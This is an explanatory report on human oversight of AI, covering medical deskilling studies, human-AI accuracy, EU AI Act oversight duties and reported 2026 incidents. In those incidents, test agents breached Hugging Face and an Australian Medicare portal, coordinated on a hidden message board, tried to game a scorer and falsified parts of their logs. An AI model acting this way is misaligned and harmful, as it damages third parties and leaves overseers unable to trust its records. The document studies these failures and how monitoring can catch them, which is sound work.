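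Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier ones. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, one might expect AI to make up for it. The rate fell both with and without AI, which suggests that patients or working conditions had also changed, though chance could explain the fall in the AI group. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits because exposure to AI had already made the doctors in those trials worse at working without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

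A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but their results before and after that period were about the same once adjusted for differences between patients.

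The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a modest decline is consistent with both. For experienced doctors in Norway, the plausible change in the odds of finding a growth after the AI period ranges from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish range is 47% to 11% lower. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also describe a study that found no decline in unaided detection during three years of AI use, but doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time.

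### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

A person working with AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. MASAI can't rule this out because it had no AI-only group. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task to compare combinations with either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

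A simple calculation shows why this might happen when the person has the final say. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, then

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The person improves on the AI only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ao*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *r* is the share of its mistakes the person corrects, and *o* is the share of its right answers the person spoils. Suppose the person spoils 2% of the right answers. If the AI is 60% accurate, they need to correct more than 3% of its mistakes to improve on it. If it is 90% accurate, they need to correct more than 18%. If it is 99% accurate, even correcting every mistake would not be enough. As AI improves, a reviewer therefore has to become much more selective about when to overrule it.

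This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A person who wrongly stops many harmless actions may still be worth having if they also prevent one disaster. A company should therefore compare the total harm from errors, including false alarms.

The average shortfall has not shrunk with newer evidence. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to update Vaccaro's analysis as new studies appear, estimates it at 0.35 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.52. This range includes the earlier estimate, so it doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. The agents find the studies, extract the numbers and combine them with minimal human involvement, so somebody needs to check the new figure.

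### What carries over to agent review

The most useful idea to borrow from MASAI is to vary how much review each item receives while still reading every item. The online shop could require two reviewers for changes to payments and one for everything else. This is more cautious than the selective review discussed earlier, in which some code merges unread. But a risk score for code would need evidence comparable to Transpara's. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations and over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, and few companies are likely to have that many confirmed agent errors.

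MASAI's reading order also resembles Mitchell and colleagues' remedy, which is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The trial didn't test the effect of the order separately, so a benefit is plausible but unproven. Experience in the subject should help too, as it did in the silent-defect experiment, though Dratsch's results suggest it isn't enough by itself.

Other conditions are much less favourable for reviewing agents. Radiologists can check Transpara's assessment against a mammogram it didn't create, but code reviewers often read code, tests and a summary that all came from the same agent. An agent's output may also include a reassuring explanation or text planted by an attacker to lower its risk score, neither of which appears in a mammogram. Recalling a woman only leads to more tests, whereas approving an agent's command may cause damage at once.

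Missed errors are also harder to count in software. MASAI's researchers could look up later diagnoses in a regional cancer registry, but a software company has no equivalent list of unnoticed defects.

Two years is also a long time to wait for results when developers replace their models every few months. MASAI used one version of Transpara throughout, and its final results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms so that they could run newer versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. A company could likewise save past agent tasks whose errors it has found, and test each new automated reviewer on them before using it.

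## Discovering agent incidents after the fact

AI developers have no equivalent of the cancer registries that screening programmes use to find cancers they missed. If an agent acts outside its permission and no safeguard stops it, the developer may instead find out from an alert, a search of old logs, or the organisation whose systems the agent entered. In several incidents in 2026, discovery took weeks or months.

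Such delays have three causes. Sometimes nobody recorded the action, and this is the only cause that better logging fixes. Sometimes a record exists but nobody notices what it contains. Sometimes people notice but don't stop the agent or warn those affected.

### When developers found out

| Agent's action | Developer discovered it | Affected party told | Public told | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
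| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, from April | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | 30 July | Not confirmed |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | By late September | Not confirmed |
| OpenAI's agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | OpenAI, searching old logs |
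| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July (it knew of the attack, but not the source) | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI linked it to its agents |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Most of the Medicare dates come from government emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through day by day. (That timeline puts the breach on 19 June, because it was already morning in Australia.)

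The evidence about Google is much weaker because it rests on a passing mention in a Ukrainian news article, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The article wrongly calls the May test the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, since Anthropic's breaches began in April. Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

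### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

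Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate runs were exchanging information, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

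Late on 4 July, the agents' activity knocked a shared internal service offline. The next day, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that other staff had seen the message board, but the leaders of the incident response did not yet know about it or understand its importance. The repairs did not change what the agents were trying to do. Within about a day the agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board.

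OpenAI has since said that it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and only later understood it as a problem with the models' behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. This may explain the response in early July, because a team focused on security would look for the vulnerability to fix and might not ask why so many agents were looking for vulnerabilities.

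Hugging Face caught the breach and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach itself, and on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

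OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a different attack. On 19 July it received an alert about agents, running on a different model, that were attacking its own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, by which time the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, because its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server.

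OpenAI could later date many of the agents' actions to the minute, going back to April, so recording was not the main problem. But people who work from logs can find only the incidents the logs contain. Known cases will therefore always make recording look better than it is.

### How Australia found out

In the Medicare case, an experimental OpenAI model was doing routine research on government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It tried the statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the model found a way in. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

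OpenAI discovered this only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search older runs. It had documented the case by 12 August, 55 days after the breach, and told the government 29 days after that. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

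OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 am to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first read it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and the public five days later. OpenAI was not solely responsible for the delay in telling the public, since the agency's security chief planned to ask it to publish nothing without the government's agreement.

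The notice was still inaccurate after a month of investigation. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for ministers on 18 September. Ten days later OpenAI said that the model had retrieved both credentials and internal files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An earlier notice might have contained more mistakes, but Services Australia could have closed the portal weeks sooner. Kwon told the hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports.

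### How investigators reviewed 70,000 messages

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what its agents had done around the time of the Hugging Face breach. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 extremely long traces of the agents' unedited reasoning.

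The three of them spent six days at OpenAI. At eight hours a day each, they would have had 144 hours in total, but spending ten seconds on each message would have taken about 194 hours for the messages alone. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

Software sorted the messages by topic. It was especially bad at telling attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories rather than report a distinction they couldn't trust. They used a random sample to estimate how far one coordinating agent's influence spread. Of 30 agents' traces, 9 showed assignments that had come from it directly or through others. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but the investigators didn't have to understand all 1,300 traces.

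By making repeat visits, the investigators also gathered more evidence and corrected at least one misunderstanding. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. After they told OpenAI that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of traces for that visit.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They don't know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They had to reconstruct message times, and their data was missing some of the agents' communication. They studied only agents that had used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so their results don't show how the rest behaved.

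The traces were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified a small part of the record of its actions. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their traces to check for cheating. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately use. That could be consistent with the investigators' finding if the monitors have a better record than the one the investigators received. But the case shows that agents may falsify a log when they expect someone to judge them by it. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

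It was also harder to establish why the agents attacked than what they did. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers to their tasks. OpenAI's report drew on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

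OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 of free model use. It could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and say this affected some drafting decisions but not their conclusions.

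They did not examine OpenAI's own response or its planned fixes. METR has since described what a full investigation would cover, including whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

Using AI to review AI also requires some trust in the reviewer. In a thread archived by The Code, one investigator writes that the team had no strong reason to think its AI tools would sabotage the work. The same person expects such investigations to get harder.

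### What OpenAI changed

Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding. The agents in research tests often wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, but nobody routinely checked what they wrote. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every case where a model can use tools.

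OpenAI also changed what staff must do after an alert. On 27 June, the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe cases. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

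The rule might not have been enough on 27 June, however, because the responders did not think the alert was false. They understood much of what the agents were doing and judged it tolerable. OpenAI is therefore also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can decide to stop a test or notify an outside organisation.

Stopping the agents was difficult even when everyone agreed they should be stopped. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. It then found another version still running, which it stopped on 29 July. It is now building tools to halt all tests of a given kind at once, and working on a way to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

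OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what to look for, and a page is useful only if someone responds well to it. OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate, and its search of old activity covered billions of runs. A hypothetical monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms per billion runs. At 30 minutes each, these would take 5,000 hours to check, and staff could tire of them as programmers tire of permission prompts.

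Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is one early sign of improvement over the 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, though the monitoring didn't prevent the hack.

### The search through older logs

OpenAI is still looking for earlier incidents. It has notified more than a hundred organisations and is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, a review it expects to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company took months to discover or disclose them.

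Some discoveries took even longer. In October 2025, a model being tested on how well it could cite public data uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. Based on the list in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, this appears to be one of the incidents that OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to find it and nearly four more to make it public on 16 September.

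On that day OpenAI also published rules for disclosing incidents. According to an Australian official's email that quotes news reports, the limit is six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for cases that need a minor investigation. If the twelve-day limit had run from 12 August for the Medicare breach, the public would have known by 28 August. But OpenAI decides how much investigation a case needs, and the email mentions no limit for cases that need a major investigation.

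Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that his company had also reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on the search's miss rate, which Anthropic could estimate by planting records of known incidents among the transcripts.

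## What European law requires of human overseers

The developers in the earlier cases mostly decided how people would supervise their agents. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for recruitment, education, law enforcement and border control, as well as safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but a coding agent that fixes the online shop's discount codes normally would not.

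A company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the category either, because the draft treats them as a single system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

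### Ranking 400 job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain advertises for a store manager and receives 400 applications. It buys an AI system that ranks them, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview from the top 20. The Act calls the company that developed the system the provider and the supermarket the deployer. If the supermarket built its own agent to sift the applications, it could have the provider's duties too.

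The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the supermarket to carry out, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

The recruiter must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly. They might need to know, for example, that it is less accurate for people who have taken career breaks. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, since a score of 82 may not mean that a candidate has an 82% chance of doing the job well.

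The recruiter must be free to disregard a ranking, override it or reverse its effects. They must also have a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias.

The supermarket has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission for every override arguably lacks that authority, even if the software provides an override button. The supermarket must also tell applicants about the system, monitor how it works, and suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

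Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short, since OpenAI apparently took about seven months to find one of its own incidents.

The power to override a ranking is useful only for applications that the recruiter reads. If the system wrongly puts a strong candidate in 212th place, the recruiter will never open that application. To catch such mistakes, the recruiter could read a random sample of the other 380. If 19 of them deserved a place in the top 20, a sample of 20 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one. The recruiter would still have to recognise the mistake, and finding one such candidate would show that the ranking had failed without identifying the other 18.

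### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. These areas include many of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

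Requiring two people to confirm each match reduces false matches but also rejects some true ones. If each person confirms 90% of true matches and judges independently, both will confirm only 81%.

The benefit depends on what "separately" means, which is unsettled. Two people could each press a button after seeing the same similarity score, or the second could see the first one's answer, as happened with the pairs of radiologists in Sweden. A draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on keeping these reviewers independent, according to the contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body.

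### When the duties start

The duties were to apply to recruitment systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The supermarket could therefore keep using an older ranking tool without Article 14 ever applying. If a public authority used the tool, both the authority and the tool's provider would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

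Companies still have little official help with how to comply. The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on compliance will follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), and the Omnibus directs the Commission to include Articles 14 and 26 in it. Spain's AI regulator has already published its own *Human oversight guideline*.

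The draft standard was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. If the Commission formally adopts the finished version as a reference for the Act, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The draft includes clauses on overloaded overseers and on testing for automation bias, which go further than the awareness of this bias that Article 14 mentions.

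### What professionals did with biased advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this kind of oversight in an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants chose which applicants to hire or lend to, with recommendations from an AI system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

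Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that participants followed the system's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, the fair system reduced gender bias in decisions but did not remove it, because people also brought their own prejudices. An overseer can therefore make a fair system's results less fair.

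Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are discriminatory, and a recruiter follows 55% of the discriminatory ones and 55% of the fair ones. The recruiter rejects 9 of the 20 discriminatory recommendations and 36 of the 80 fair ones. The catch rate and the false alarm rate are both 45%, which is no better than rejecting 45% of recommendations at random. The experiment doesn't prove that participants were this bad at telling recommendations apart, because it compared a fair system with a biased one. People could follow the same share of advice from each system and still reject different kinds of recommendation.

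The 55% figure also doesn't show that participants trusted the AI too much. An earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both descriptions could fit the same data, because people who ignore a recommendation can still agree with it by chance. Someone choosing between two applicants by tossing a coin would match the AI's choice half the time. The experiment is better evidence that people failed to correct bias than that they deferred to the AI.

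Discrimination is especially hard to catch one decision at a time. Suppose the supermarket's 400 applicants are half men and half women, and the system puts 15 men and 5 women in the top 20. Each choice might look reasonable on its own, and only the totals would suggest a problem. The men might be better qualified, so the totals wouldn't prove discrimination, but the recruiter would have reason to investigate. A provider could show these totals beside the ranking, which might help more than a warning about automation bias.

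In follow-up interviews, professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training in how the system works would not resolve that conflict. The experiment was a simulation, so it can't show how recruiters would behave with real applicants and legal duties.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules assume abilities people don't have. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some emphasize that officials are free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green finds little evidence that people can do what these policies require.

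He also argues that the policies can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. The supermarket might hesitate to buy a ranking tool known to disadvantage women. If the law lets it appoint a recruiter to correct the tool's mistakes, it may buy the tool anyway and blame the recruiter when the mistakes continue. The provider and the managers who chose the tool would then escape much of the responsibility.

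Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Public approval would be hard to apply to a supermarket, but a company could still be required to test its overseers before relying on them.

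A trial of human oversight may not resemble daily work, and its results may go out of date when the provider updates the model. Smaller organisations may also struggle to pay for one. These problems are reasons to share tests between organisations and repeat them, but they don't justify assuming that untested oversight works.

### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight often fails but argue that it can work if the four conditions described earlier are met. They assess Article 14 against these conditions. Its stop and override powers give the recruiter causal power, and its rules on understanding and interpretation support epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control. Article 14 does much less to ensure fitting intentions, and the supermarket's duty to support its overseers doesn't remove the recruiter's own incentive to fill the job quickly.

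This account is compatible with Green's proposal because the four conditions suggest what an institution should test. The remaining disagreement is whether a regulator should count a human overseer as a safeguard before anyone has shown that they are met.

*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion article by researchers, also takes a middle position. It cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers want the Act to require tests of whether oversight works.

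It is unclear how far the Act already requires evidence that overseers catch errors. Article 9 tells providers to test that their systems meet requirements that include Article 14, which calls for "effective" human oversight but sets no minimum catch rate. A regulator could therefore require providers to measure how many planted errors overseers catch, as in the tests of code reviewers. It could also accept a demonstration that the override button works and the manual explains automation bias.

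The duty on automation bias is particularly easy to meet without reducing the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but Skitka's "Verify" labels did not reduce students' errors, and clinicians have followed wrong advice from systems they knew to be unreliable. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware. They object that the Act gives this duty mainly to providers, although the causes of automation bias include working conditions that only the deployer controls. They want the technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers responsible.

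### From single decisions to long runs

Now suppose the supermarket replaces its ranking system with an agent. Overnight, the agent reads the 400 applications, looks up references, rejects 380 people by email and books interviews with the other 20.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With a single ranking | With the overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output | Compare a score with the application | Make sense of hundreds of steps, or rely on a summary |
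| Disregard or override it | Invite someone the system ranked low | Change the shortlist, if the agent waits for approval |
| Reverse it | Correct the list before anyone acts on it | Apologise for a rejection, since nobody can unsend the email |
| Monitor it and notice anomalies | Look for patterns across many rankings | Watch the run or respond to alerts |
| Stop it safely | Stop using the list | Halt the run without leaving interviews half booked |

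The requirements on interpreting and overriding a system's output most naturally fit the approval of a single decision, as does the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. The requirements on monitoring and stopping a system fit supervision over many steps. Stopping a system may be difficult in practice, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face breach.

Apart from the biometric rule, Article 14 does not expressly require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, though other laws may. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, which could include automatic rejections.

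It is also unsettled how much of the oversight an automated reviewer could do. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system, so software presumably can't replace them entirely. But a provider could argue that an automated reviewer is one of its built-in safeguards, with a person handling escalations. That person might not know enough about the run to oversee it effectively, and researchers do not yet seem to have tested Article 14's requirements on agents.

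The draft standard divides oversight into reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also has a clause for cases where people can't intervene in real time, which suggests that its drafters expect some systems to act faster than a person can follow. A review the next morning could satisfy the Act for some tasks, but would come too late for the 380 rejected applicants. The supermarket could have the agent prepare the emails overnight and hold them until the recruiter has checked the totals and read a sample of the rejected applications.
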